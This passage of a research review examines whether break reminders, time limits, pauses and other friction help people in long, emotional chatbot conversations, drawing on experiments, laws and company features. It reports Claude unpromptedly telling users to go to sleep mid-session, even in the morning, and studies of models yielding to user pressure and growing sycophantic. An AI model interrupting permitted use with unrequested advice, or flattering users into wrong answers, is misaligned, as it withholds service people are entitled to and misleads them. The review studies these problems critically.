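The company doesn't seem to have been aiming for much more. Boise State Public Radio (2024) quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and who said the aim was to improve public trust through media coverage. According to ABC News in *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the lawsuit also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about eleven minutes a day. A separate complaint from the North Carolina Department of Justice (2024) lists the "limit" among features that do not work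 as TikTok says they do. These are the states' accusations, and TikTok has said that Kentucky's complaint takes outdated documents out of context, but the 1.5-minute figure comes from the company's own experiment.

The reports don't cover whether the effect faded or whether teenagers went to other apps, but the reduction was so small that either would have made little difference. The case shows that prompts can have little effect and that companies need to measure what they do. A chatbot company could truthfully announce break reminders and receive credit for them without ever finding out whether anyone took a break.

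### A limit people agreed to keep

A 2025 trial, *Causal effects of social media use*, shows how much a time limit can achieve when people agree to it. The researchers asked one group to spend no more than 30 minutes a day on social media, left messaging apps unrestricted, and recorded everyone's phone use with an app. The table gives average minutes a day.

| Type of use | Group | Before | During the limit | Afterwards |
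|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Limited | 84 | 20 | 80 |
| Social media | Control | 80 | 81 | 103 |
| Messaging | Limited | 48 | 47 | 50 |
| Messaging | Control | 45 | 45 | 51 |
| All phone use | Limited | 198 | 129 | 198 |
| All phone use | Control | 245 | 238 | 276 |

Social media use fell by 64 minutes a day and total phone use by 69, so people did not move the time to other apps on their phones. They may have moved it to a laptop or television. When the limit ended, use returned almost to its previous level.

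The strength of the limit may not explain the large difference from TikTok. These participants had volunteered for an experiment, knew that researchers could see their screen time, and had a clear number to stay under. TikTok's teenagers hadn't asked for a limit, and nobody was checking whether they kept it. A session limit that a chatbot user chooses in advance might therefore do more than the same limit set by the company.

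### Reminders in the middle of a session

The studies closest to a chatbot's break reminder test interruptions on people who are already absorbed in something. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to an app called Wellspent or to no treatment. Wellspent users named the apps that gave them trouble and set their own limits. When they passed a limit, a full-screen reminder suggested something they had said they would rather be doing and let them leave or continue.

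Wellspent's users reduced their time on their most problematic app by about 29 minutes a day compared with the control group. People left the app within a minute after 33% of reminders in the first week of use and 34% in the second, so the effect showed no sign of fading over that short period. The researchers did not measure time on other apps.

There were 19,522 reminders in the first week, or about 80 per day for each of the 35 people. Some users complained that a bug made reminders return after they had dismissed them. This is very different from a single notice after three hours. The estimate is also uncertain. Only 45 of the 70 participants supplied screen-time figures, and Wellspent's users had started higher, at 77 minutes a day against 59, so their use might have dropped somewhat anyway. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes Wellspent.

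People in the trial spent less time on the app, but the main outcome, problematic social media use, did not reliably improve. It covers things like neglecting work or studies. People's confidence in their ability to regulate their use did not reliably improve either, nor did their general well-being, according to an earlier report on the same trial.

Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) compared a plain pop-up with two kinds of friction that build up gradually in *Can't Stop*. For a week, an app interrupted 104 people whenever they had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes without a break, choosing one of three interruptions at random. The pop-up told them it was time to take a break and had a "Dismiss" button. The other two took three and a half minutes to reach full strength, one by covering the screen with dark spots and the other by making the phone vibrate harder and more often.

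People stopped scrolling after a median of 7 seconds with the pop-up, 28 seconds with the vibrations and 56 seconds with the spots. Those who stopped about 15 seconds after the pop-up appeared rated it highest, and those who took longer rated it lower, which suggests that it works quickly or hardly at all. Impulsive people rated the pop-up well above the gradual kinds.

These times are probably shorter than they would be in ordinary life. The researchers paid participants £0.50 for each completed questionnaire, and a questionnaire appeared only after someone stopped scrolling, so participants had a small incentive to stop. Every session that reached 15 minutes also had some kind of interruption, so the experiment can't show how soon people would have stopped without one.

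The median gap before the next long session was 3.4 hours, and people returned within five minutes in about 14% of cases. The app recorded only sessions of at least 15 minutes, so someone who went straight back for ten minutes would have counted as still away. This may be partly why the gaps look so much longer than those of the slot players, who were back within seconds.

For chatbots, the comparison suggests that gradually slowing replies may work less well than telling people plainly how long they have been talking. Meinhardt and colleagues also mention an earlier study of their own in which sleepy people were more willing to accept an interruption but less likely to act on it. The person in the example might agree with the reminder at one in the morning and still keep typing. They also have more reason to stay than someone watching videos, because they are waiting for an answer.

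### Choices made hot and cold

Designers often defend friction by saying that it makes people think. *The case against efficiency*, a 2026 overview of friction in social media, says only that interrupting automatic reactions is "presumed" to encourage more deliberate evaluation. Phone studies rarely test this presumption, because they measure how often people open apps and how long they use them. Research on decisions comes closer to testing it.

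The economist George Loewenstein distinguishes "hot" states, such as anger, fear, hunger and craving, from the "cold" state of being calm. People in one state are bad at imagining themselves in the other, which Loewenstein calls the hot-cold empathy gap. An angry person underestimates how much the anger is shaping what they want and expects to go on wanting it. A calm person underestimates how strongly they will feel, and how differently they will act, the next time they are angry.

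Read and van Leeuwen (1998) showed the effect by asking office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery the following week. Some would receive it just after lunch, when they were unlikely to be hungry. In that group, 42% of the people who were hungry while choosing picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten.

Someone who has spent three hours writing about old quarrels may be making the same mistake on a larger scale, because they are hurt while making a decision that will still affect them in a year. This is the best argument for waiting until morning to decide.

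But the gap runs in both directions. At breakfast, when the partner is pleasant, the person may underestimate how miserable the evenings are. Anger can also be informative, since people are usually angry about something. A calm choice isn't necessarily better informed than an angry one, and someone who only decides at breakfast may stay for years in a relationship that is bad at night. It might help to write down the reasons while they are vivid and judge them the next day.

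A pause also doesn't guarantee that anyone cools down. In a 2002 experiment by Brad Bushman, 600 students received insulting comments on their essays from a supposed partner. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who insulted them, others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and a third group sat quietly for two minutes. Those who thought about the person who insulted them ended up angriest and most aggressive, and those who sat quietly were the least aggressive. Someone who spends a five-minute break rereading the chat is closer to the group that kept thinking about the insult.

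### Delaying an angry choice

Economists study angry choices with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse low ones, partly out of anger at being treated unfairly.

In an experiment Grimm and Mengel published in 2011, some people responded to an offer as soon as they saw it, while others first spent about ten minutes filling in a questionnaire. *Prosocial behavior and gender* reports that 84 people responded immediately and 132 after the delay. People accepted fewer than 20% of low offers without a delay, compared with 60% to 80% after one. This is a very large effect for a ten-minute delay, although the questionnaire may have contributed by distracting people from the offer.

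Longer delays have had less effect. Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg (2001) made people wait an hour and found no clear reduction in refusals. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015) ran a large online negotiation experiment with a 24-hour cooling-off period. The wait reduced refusals when people were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they were dividing modest amounts of cash. Waiting a day may have let some people calm down, but it can't have been enough by itself to reduce refusals.

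It is also debatable whether accepting is the better choice. Someone who takes a low offer leaves with more money, but someone who refuses may be standing by a principle they would still endorse a month later. If a delay makes people more willing to accept unfair terms, it may nudge the person in the running example towards staying with someone who treats them badly.

A delay can also make people harsher. In an experiment reported in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), people played a game in which a partner could cooperate or exploit them, then decided whether to pay to punish the partner. Some decided immediately, typically in under three seconds. Others had to wait through a 30-second countdown, with instructions to think carefully about whether and how to punish. The delay increased the punishment of partners who had exploited them. In a further experiment,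 people who thought about their own interests punished less than people who thought about fairness.

The person in the example could spend a pause thinking about fairness, the lease, or being alone at Christmas, and each could lead to a different view. The length of the pause doesn't determine which of these they think about. A reflective prompt could influence it, but a designer who writes "think about what is fair" or "think about what is good for you" has taken a side.

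Very little research measures how well people reason after a delay. *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) does so for online discussions. In its first study, 100 people wrote short comments on an issue after thinking about it for different lengths of time. There was a best length, and extra time was most useful to people who would otherwise have thought for less than that. A second study tested four ways of encouraging 72 people to take longer, including a fixed time and an alert message. All four made people think for longer, but none improved the quality of the discussion more than the others. Someone who has already spent three hours on one question probably doesn't need more time to think, but may have run out of new things to consider.

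### Waiting periods and cooling-off rights

Some laws delay the act itself, which a chatbot lock-out can't do. In the United States, laws requiring a wait of a few days before receiving a gun reduced gun homicides by about 17%, according to Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), who compared states as they adopted and abolished such laws. A few days seem to be enough for some violent intentions to pass. Preventing a killing is clearly a benefit, but never sending a message to a partner could turn out well or badly.

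China applies a waiting period to a decision much like the one in the example. Since January 2021, couples who agree to divorce have had to wait 30 days after applying, and either spouse can withdraw during that time. They must then appear together within another 30 days to collect the certificate, or the application lapses. Civil affairs offices registered about 3.7 million divorces in 2020 and 2.1 million in 2021, a fall of 43%.

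Some of those couples may have changed their minds. But others had hurried to divorce before the rule took effect, and some could turn to the courts, where it doesn't apply. A spouse who wanted to divorce could also lose the chance because the other didn't turn up. We can't tell from the number of divorces whether a couple reconciled or just missed an appointment.

When people write such rules themselves, they seem to want waiting periods as well as strict limits. In *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment on limits to risky behaviour, participants tended to combine the two rather than replace strict limits with waiting periods.

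Consumer law often lets people act at once instead, and gives them time to change their minds afterwards. American buyers have three days to cancel many sales made at their homes, and buyers in the European Union have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. Americans seldom seem to use their right to cancel. When the legal scholar Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses covered by cooling-off rules for a 2014 article, they reported that few customers cancelled, and many of the businesses could recall no cancellations.

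Most customers may have been happy with what they bought. Others may not have known about the right to cancel, not got round to using it, or grown attached to the purchase. After a waiting period, people still have to act to get the gun or the divorce, whereas customers with a right to cancel keep the vacuum cleaner unless they act.

In the example, a waiting period would hold the draft message until eight in the morning and then ask the person to confirm it. With a right to cancel, the message would go out at one and the person could take it back later, but the partner might already have read it. The waiting period would probably change more outcomes, but some of the change would come from forgetting, tiredness or dread rather than deliberation.

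### The pull of unfinished business

A pause can also make people more eager to continue. In the 1920s, two psychologists in Kurt Lewin's group in Berlin interrupted people partway through tasks such as puzzles. Bluma Zeigarnik reported that people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones. Maria Ovsiankina reported that people tended to resume the interrupted tasks when they had the chance, without being told to.

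A 2025 meta-analysis by Ghibellini and Meier supports only one of these findings. People did not generally remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones, but they did generally tend to resume them. This tendency fits the theory of craving in gambling described earlier, and it doesn't require assuming that the activity is addictive.

The person in the example has at least two unfinished tasks, the decision and the draft, so the finding predicts they will come back soon after a forced break. A quick return would therefore be weak evidence of how attached they are to the chatbot.

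Masicampo and Baumeister (2011) found that unfulfilled goals intruded on people's thoughts and disrupted their work on other tasks, but that the interference disappeared once they had made a specific plan for pursuing the goal later. A break notice could therefore ask when the person wants to return to the question and save the conversation until then. A plan such as "tomorrow at ten, after I've talked to my sister" might let them sleep when a countdown wouldn't. Nelson and Meyvis, however, give a reason to expect that the conversation will have regained some of its intensity by then.

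### Breaks that refresh an experience

People get used to both pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and a break partly undoes this. Nelson and Meyvis (2008) found that a short interruption made a massage more enjoyable and an irritating noise more irritating. People generally expected the opposite, so they chose breaks in unpleasant experiences and avoided them in pleasant ones.

For a late-night conversation, the prediction depends on how the conversation feels to the person. If the chatbot is mainly a comfort, its tenth reassurance is probably less effective than its first. After a fifteen-minute break, reassurance may feel fresh again. A break reminder could then keep the person talking longer than if they had not been interrupted, especially in an affectionate conversation with a companion chatbot.

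If going over the quarrels is mainly painful, a break should make resuming hurt more, which might persuade the user to stop. It might also make the relationship seem worse than it did before the break, although nothing about the partner has changed. The experiments used simple sensations that lasted minutes, so it is uncertain whether these effects occur in a conversation that mixes comfort with distress. Somewhat reassuringly, longer breaks did not lead the slot players in Norway to bet more when they returned.

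### Hurrying to beat the stop

An expected interruption can change behaviour before it happens. Many stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount, to give investors time to assess the news. Some economists argue that this causes a magnet effect, in which traders who see the limit approaching rush to sell while they can, pushing prices towards it.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January, the index fell 5% soon after the market opened. When trading resumed, the index reached the 7% limit in a couple of minutes. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading.

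The market was already falling, though, and prices might have dropped as fast without any limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange, and an American industry working group found no significant sign of one when it reviewed the four market-wide halts of March 2020. The effect may occur only during a panic, or when a rule is new and its second limit is close to the first.

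If this effect applied to conversations, it would be strongest when users can see the lock-out coming, and a limit that worked as designed could hasten a decision it was meant to delay. Suppose a chatbot shows a countdown to a lock-out at one o'clock. At ten to one, the person stops describing how they feel and demands a verdict. At five to, they ask for a final version of the message, and at two minutes to, they send it because they will soon be unable to check it with the chatbot.

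Hiding the countdown would prevent the rush, but the lock-out would then be more likely to interrupt the person mid-thought. Traders also compete to sell before others do, whereas nobody is racing the person to send a message. The person could remove the pressure themselves by deciding at ten in the evening, before the first quarrel comes up, not to send anything that night.

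## What has been tested in chatbots themselves?

Researchers have tried several kinds of friction in chatbots, mostly on people who were writing short texts or chatting for half an hour or less. Making people do some of the thinking themselves has worked somewhat better than making them wait, but the gains are mainly in memory and speed rather than better decisions. Well-timed pauses may even draw people further into a conversation. Removing the old text from a chat restores the model's answers much more reliably than telling it to start again.

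### Six frictions in a writing task

Chen and Gero built two interfaces for each of their three kinds of friction: asking more of the user, restricting access and reshaping the output. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one paragraph with each of the six interfaces, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. After each paragraph, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Later they did 50 easy sums to clear their short-term memory, then tried to rewrite their paragraphs from memory (recall) and to pick out their own sentences from sets of four (recognition).

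Ownership averaged 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot. The table gives the rise above that, and the kinds of memory that reliably improved.

| Interface | How it works | Rise in ownership | Memory improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Users must write at least 20 words and get a reply about half as long as their message | 1.92 | Recall |
| User Echo | Users draft their own answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 | Neither |
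| Hold Reveal | Users can read the reply only while holding down four keys | 1.00 | Recall |
| Timer Lockout | Users can read the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | Recall |
| Less is More | The chatbot writes one sentence per turn | 1.38 | Recall and recognition |
| Elenchus | The chatbot only asks questions | 2.25 | Recall and recognition |

Writing without AI beat all six frictions. It raised ownership by 2.71 points, and recall scores averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot and about 0.78 for Elenchus. It was also quicker than any of the frictions. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier.

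Less is More and Elenchus did best on memory, and neither gave people a finished text. User Echo required people to write something first, but the chatbot could then give them a complete paragraph. Chen and Gero suggest that one contribution at the start may not be enough. A reflective prompt might fail in the same way if the person answers it once and the chatbot then gives a full verdict on their relationship.

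Restricting access often drew participants' attention to the restriction. One participant became preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas. People also found ways around the frictions. To reach Think Multiplier's minimum length, one padded messages with strings of single letters and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written.

Chen and Gero dropped a design that withheld each reply for a long time, because it might feel punitive. They had borrowed the idea from Forest, a focus app in which a virtual tree has to finish growing before the session ends, and thought it could suit a design meant to make people stop. Their experiment therefore did not test whether long lock-outs work.

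A 20-word minimum would change little for the person deciding whether to leave their partner, since they are already writing long messages. One-sentence replies might prolong the conversation, because people sent an average of 6.04 messages with Less is More and 2.13 with the ordinary chatbot. Elenchus looks more promising, but it annoyed a participant who had already settled on an argument and only wanted material to support it. By one in the morning, the person in the example may also only want support for a decision they have already made.

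### Thinking first or only waiting

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied "cognitive forcing functions", which require people to reason about a problem before they see an AI's recommendation. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), Su, Rimell and colleagues report that such steps can make people less likely to follow wrong advice but often make a system less pleasant to use.

Later studies suggest that the best time for AI help depends on the circumstances. Qin and colleagues (2025) found that writers had more original ideas if they thought on their own before using a language model. Zhi and colleagues (2026) found that early access to a model helped people think critically when they were short of time but could do harm when they had enough. The person in the example has all night, so early access may do them harm, unless a countdown to a lock-out makes them feel rushed.

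Delay alone also has some support. In a 2019 experiment by Park and colleagues, people relied more on a slow algorithm than on a fast one when its advice was accurate, and less when its advice was inaccurate. The wait seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad, so this result comes closer to showing better judgment than most results on delay do.

People usually think and wait at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. Su and colleagues tried to separate them in an experiment with 398 people, who each wrote an essay on the four-day working week using two sources in favour and two against. They then judged, without AI help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages contained an error of evidence or reasoning.

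One group wrote the essay alone and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third group had a chatbot that only guided them, as a tutor might, until their own draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. After that, it would write text for them. Su and colleagues call this "Engage-to-Unlock".

The fourth group had the same chatbot, but its text-writing mode unlocked after a set time. Each person was paired with someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group and got the mode after as many minutes as their partner had taken to earn it, whatever they had written themselves. Of the 60 people in this group who received the mode before finishing, 16 had written nothing and only 22 had met the Engage-to-Unlock group's conditions.

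| Group | Messages to the AI | Share of essay matching the AI's text | Writing time | Time judging passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 22.6 min | 21.0 min |
| Ordinary chatbot | 3.4 | 47% | 23.3 min | 22.2 min |
| Unlocked by the clock | 5.4 | 25% | 27.6 min | 20.3 min |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 7.7 | 27% | 28.0 min | 17.4 min |

The two groups with a locked mode used similar amounts of the AI's text, roughly half as much as the ordinary chatbot group. The delay, or the guidance people had while waiting, was apparently enough to reduce copying. Having to think first also led people to send more messages and later judge the passages about three minutes faster than the group with the clock.

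It did not make their judgments more accurate. All four groups judged between 62% and 66% of the passages correctly. The Engage-to-Unlock group found and correctly classified 44% of the flawed passages, compared with 45% for the group with the clock and 38% for the ordinary chatbot group, but these differences were not statistically reliable. Once people had spotted a flaw, the Engage-to-Unlock group identified its type correctly more often than the ordinary chatbot group (90% against 78%), but not reliably more often than the group with the clock (84%).

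Su and colleagues suggest that people who engaged early came to know the sources better and so needed less time later. But members of the group without AI did all their own thinking and still took 21 minutes, which counts against this explanation. The comparison with the clock is also flawed, because the researchers recruited that group separately, after the others, instead of assigning people to it at random. A software fault also kept the text-writing mode from 14 of its 94 members.

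A chatbot could apply a similar rule before drafting a message to someone's partner. But a user who has spent a long conversation arguing for leaving that partner would already have met the condition set for the essay writers. The rule would have to require something the user hadn't yet written, such as the best reason to stay.

### Pauses that keep people talking

The experiments so far used friction that users were meant to notice. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead tested pauses meant to feel natural. They studied ten videos of counselling conversations and drew up eight strategies, each with its own trigger and pause length. When a user sends a message, a language model chooses the strategy that seems to fit.

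After a vague or contradictory message, the chatbot waits two or three seconds and asks the user to say more. When someone sounds hopeless, it waits five or six seconds before gently suggesting another way to see things. When someone is in intense distress, it suggests slow breathing and then stays silent for up to 16 seconds. It displays the status "reflecting quietly" so that the silence doesn't look like a fault. Two researchers later checked its choices and agreed with 86% of them overall, and 81% in conversations about relationships.

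Direct questions such as "What should I do?" get an immediate answer. This makes sense for a question about job applications, but in the running example, the most important question of the evening would get the fastest reply.

Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 50 people to this chatbot or to one that always replied as quickly as it could. Participants read a story about a person with a problem, then talked to the chatbot as that person, once about a career and once about a relationship. Those with the pausing chatbot found it more humanlike and the conversation smoother. They exchanged more messages with it and used more emotional words. They trusted it more as a caring listener in the career conversations, but not reliably in the relationship ones.

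So a pause of a few seconds can deepen involvement, even though a designer may want to reduce it three hours into a session. A pause may also make advice more persuasive. One participant asked whether it was all right to check a partner's phone and found the answer more convincing because it had taken longer. Both chatbots used the same model, so the slower advice was not necessarily better.

The pauses may not explain the whole effect, because the two chatbots also had different instructions. The researchers found that the chatbots' replies covered similar subjects, but adding "Can you tell me more?" to a reply hardly changes its subject and gives people a reason to write again. Some participants disliked the slower chatbot and suspected that it was malfunctioning.

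If a user sent nothing for 60 seconds, the pausing chatbot could write "I'm still here if you want to continue." That might comfort someone searching for words, but it would also interrupt someone who had just put the phone down to take a break.

### Questions that lean one way

Reflective prompts can also be part of a conversation. The largest test used motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change instead of telling them to. In *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,719 social media users to one of four conversations with an AI interviewer. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes on average.

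In the version focused on change, the interviewer asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was to them to cut down. If they said 5, it asked why they hadn't given a lower number, so they had to produce reasons for cutting down. A balanced version also asked why they hadn't given a higher number, which brings out reasons to carry on. In a third version, the interviewer argued openly for cutting down, cited research and pressed people to commit to a plan. A control group talked about how they spent their days.

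The table compares each version with the control group. Motivation is in standard deviations.

| Version | Motivation to cut down, straight afterwards | Motivation two weeks later | Reported social media use two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on change | +0.52 | +0.15 | 11–12 minutes less a day |
| Balanced | +0.21 | +0.07 (not reliable) | 11–12 minutes less a day |
| Open persuasion | +0.43 | +0.16 | 24 minutes less a day |

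Only the 24-minute fall was clearly more than chance, and these figures are people's own estimates. But when money was at stake, people who got the version focused on change were also willing to pay $0.82 more for an app that limits social media use than the control group's average of $3.00.

The balanced conversation came closest to deliberation and changed people's motivation least. This isn't necessarily a failure, because Chopra and colleagues measured how much people wanted to change but not how well they had thought about it.

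The researchers also had a good reason to encourage less social media use, because 82% of participants said before the conversation that they used it more than they would ideally like to. Nobody can assume that a person talking about leaving a partner similarly wants to leave. "How important is it to you to leave, and why not a lower number?" draws out only reasons to leave, even though it sounds neutral. To avoid taking a side, a designer would also need to include "Why not a higher number?"

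Open persuasion worked, even though theories of reactance predict that it will often backfire. It might therefore also work when a chatbot tells users to go to bed, as Claude has done. However, these participants had agreed to an interview, and they weren't being interrupted while doing something they wanted to continue.

*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an assistant for personal decisions. Users choose a decision and write down their thoughts about it without help. The assistant then asks questions and avoids telling them what to do. One version keeps a profile of the user's thoughts so far and uses it to choose between asking more about a topic and raising a new one. The study compared this version with one that had no profile, which tests whether the profile helps but not whether the assistant is better than a notebook.

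In a follow-up, *Why This and Not That?* (2026), the assistant tells users what pattern it has noticed and lets them choose what to do next. It might point out to the person in the example that they have written a lot about the quarrels and almost nothing about what they want next year. "End the conversation" is always the last option. Unlike an ordinary break reminder, this design shows people what they may have left out at the same time as it offers them a way to stop.

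### Resetting or reminding the model

An interruption can also try to undo what a long conversation has done to the model. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this with seven fairly small open models and multiple-choice questions. A scripted user kept insisting on a wrong answer, then withdrew the pressure in one of several ways. Shnaidman measured what remained of its influence:

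gap = probability of the wrong answer after the reset − probability of the same answer in a clean chat

On a set of difficult questions, the model Mistral-7B gave the user's wrong answer a probability of 0.091 in a clean chat and 0.915 under pressure. After the user asked it to reset the conversation and ignore the earlier messages, the probability was still 0.750. Some models recovered much better. For one model, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probability rose from 0.096 to 0.926 under pressure and fell to 0.107 after the reset request.

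There were 14 combinations to restore, from seven models and two sets of questions. Asking for a reset fully restored only two, and having the user admit to being wrong also restored two. Telling the model to check its own answer restored three. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored 11, and removing it restored all 14.

The perfect score is to be expected, because a chat without its history is practically a clean chat. The summary is more useful in practice, since it can keep facts that the user would otherwise have to retype. Length itself did not seem to be the problem, because neutral conversations left no gap. In five of the worst cases, removing the user's more forceful messages narrowed the gap from 0.462 to 0.278, and the gap closed only when all the pressure was gone. A memory feature that brings even a little of the old conversation into a new chat might therefore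 preserve some of its influence.

If larger models behave similarly, typing "ignore what I said about him" may not undo three hours of complaints, though a new chat might. But the experiment used questions with right answers, and a question about a relationship has no clear right answer. When Shnaidman left the pressure in place and added trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, but the evidence was based on the answer key. In the example, the closest equivalent would be the partner's side of the story, which the chatbot doesn't have.

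Models tend to drift from their instructions as a conversation goes on, and a milder remedy is to remind them of those instructions. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 simulated conversations in which models played students with ADHD. Repeating the full instructions reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Reminders on a fixed schedule worked about as well as reminders sent when software detected drift.

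Instructions tailored to what had gone wrong reduced drift by 87%. That figure may overstate the effect, because the model that wrote the instructions had access to ratings on the same questionnaire used to measure drift. No method removed drift completely. *Drift No More?* (2025) also found that reminders of the goal helped, and that drift levelled off.

Getting a model to follow its instructions more closely is an improvement only if the instructions are good. A companion app may instruct its model to play a devoted lover, and reminding the model of that instruction late at night would make it stick more closely to the role.

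*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) proposes a different, untested check. A system could compare the model's reply with the one it would give without the earlier conversation, and end the chat if the model had become too flattering. The trigger would be the model's behaviour rather than the user's. None of this work on models measured whether better replies help people make better decisions.

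### What the nearest studies leave out

A search of research preprints found no randomised trial of breaks in long sessions with a companion chatbot, though companies may have run such trials without publishing them. The closest published studies each lack something that matters in the example, usually attachment, distress, hours of use or real stakes.

Attachment takes time, and few experiments last long enough to study it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with the same design as the MIT and OpenAI trial covered earlier, which did not test interruptions. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations when the researchers assigned people personal topics, and about 10% when people could talk about anything. Much of the intimacy therefore came from the assignment, whereas people who seek out a companion choose that intimacy themselves.

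In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), one session with a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs about a breakup reduced their distress more than filling in questionnaires alone. The difference was clear after seven days and smaller after a month. Some participants asked for shorter replies, fewer questions at once and a different pace. The study compared the chatbot only with no chatbot, so it did not test a slower version or one with a break.

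None of these experiments required anyone to chat for close to three hours at a stretch. In the farewell experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, people talked for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. In the 28-day trial, the daily minimum of five minutes adds up to two hours and twenty minutes, less than the person in the example spends chatting in one evening.

The stakes were also mostly low. An essay on the four-day week does not commit anyone to anything, and Jiang and colleagues' participants discussed someone else's relationship.

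## What do companies and laws now require, and what has come of it?

Companies and lawmakers have introduced interruptions without waiting for trials in long, emotional conversations. ChatGPT has shown break reminders since August 2025. New York and California require notices every three hours, and China requires them every two hours. From July 2027, California will also require chatbots to stop children's chats after an hour unless a parent changes the setting. OpenAI does not appear to have published results for its reminder. The main committee analysis of California's new limits cites evidence that chatbots can cause harm, but no evidence that limits of this length would prevent it.

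### Reminders and controls from the companies

ChatGPT's reminder is a small pop-up headed "Just checking in". Under the heading are the question "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button closes the conversation, so someone who agrees it is time to stop still has to leave by themselves. The gambling and one sec experiments suggest an exit button would help.

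OpenAI has not disclosed how long "a while" is. The company wrote that it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear so that they feel "natural and helpful". This makes the feature hard to study from outside, because two people, or one person in two different months, may see it after different lengths of time. Clicks on the "This was helpful" button could show that people liked the reminder, but not that they took a break.

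When the reminder appeared, 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* was sceptical that such prompts work "without seeing actual data", and OpenAI's announcement contained none. The announcement said that the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A break reminder is compatible with that measure, since a person who stops at one in the morning and comes back at breakfast counts as a success. But frequent returns can also be a sign of dependence, as the survey by Milton and colleagues suggested.

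Character.AI added a notice that appeared after an hour of use. In October 2025, after several lawsuits, including one over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, the company announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats. The ban goes much further than any break, and it also means the company can no longer test whether the notice works for teenagers in those chats.

Other large providers have mostly added controls for parents. A July 2026 analysis by a California legislative committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), lists the main ones:

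| Company | Controls for teenagers or children |
|---|---|
| Meta | Daily time limits, summaries of chats for parents, limits on topics and on which chatbots teenagers can use |
| OpenAI | Linked parent accounts, the option to switch off memory and chat history, alerts to parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress |
| Snap | Parents can restrict access to the My AI chatbot |
| Google | Stricter content rules for teenagers using Gemini, and lessons on responsible use for new accounts |
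| xAI | A children's mode for Grok that filters mature topics, with settings behind a PIN |

Only Meta's entry includes a time limit. Most of the others affect what the chatbot will discuss or remember, or whom the company alerts. None of them would help an adult deciding whether to leave their partner. That person would see ChatGPT's pop-up at an unknown time, or whatever reminders and quiet hours they had set on Claude.

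### When Claude told people to go to bed

In the spring of 2026, Claude drew attention for telling users to go to sleep, an interruption that Anthropic apparently hadn't planned. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) found that hundreds of people on Reddit had described the advice over several months. Claude told one of them to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". A user who often got the advice at 8:30 in the morning wrote that Claude would suggest picking things up again "in the morning".

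Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behaviour a "character tic" and wrote that the company hoped to fix it in future models. Nobody has confirmed the cause. Outside experts suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude was repeating phrases common in its training text, that hidden instructions had influenced it, or that it was winding up conversations as they neared the maximum length it could process.

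A user who is told to sleep at 8:30 in the morning can see that the advice doesn't depend on the time. If Claude is as likely to suggest bed at breakfast as at midnight, a person can reasonably ignore the suggestion even at one in the morning, because it carries no information about how late it is. This goes further than Cranor's warning about frequent alerts, because people may ignore a frequent but accurate alert out of fatigue, but they have good reason to ignore an inaccurate one.

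The episode also led people to guess at Anthropic's motives. Some thought the company was looking after users' wellbeing, and others thought it wanted to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considered both explanations unlikely because Claude has no information about how much a person has been using it. A notice that gives a reason users can check, such as "you have been chatting for three hours", gives them less cause for suspicion.

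These anecdotes come from people who chose to post, and nobody measured whether they trusted Claude less afterwards or went to bed earlier. Losing some trust might not be bad. If the chatbot had spent three hours telling the person in the example that they were right about their partner, an obvious mistake about the time of day might remind them that the chatbot could be wrong about the partner too.

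### What the laws require

The table covers rules in New York, California and China that interrupt or limit conversations, and one New York law that takes a different approach.

| Law | Trigger | Who it covers | Action | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
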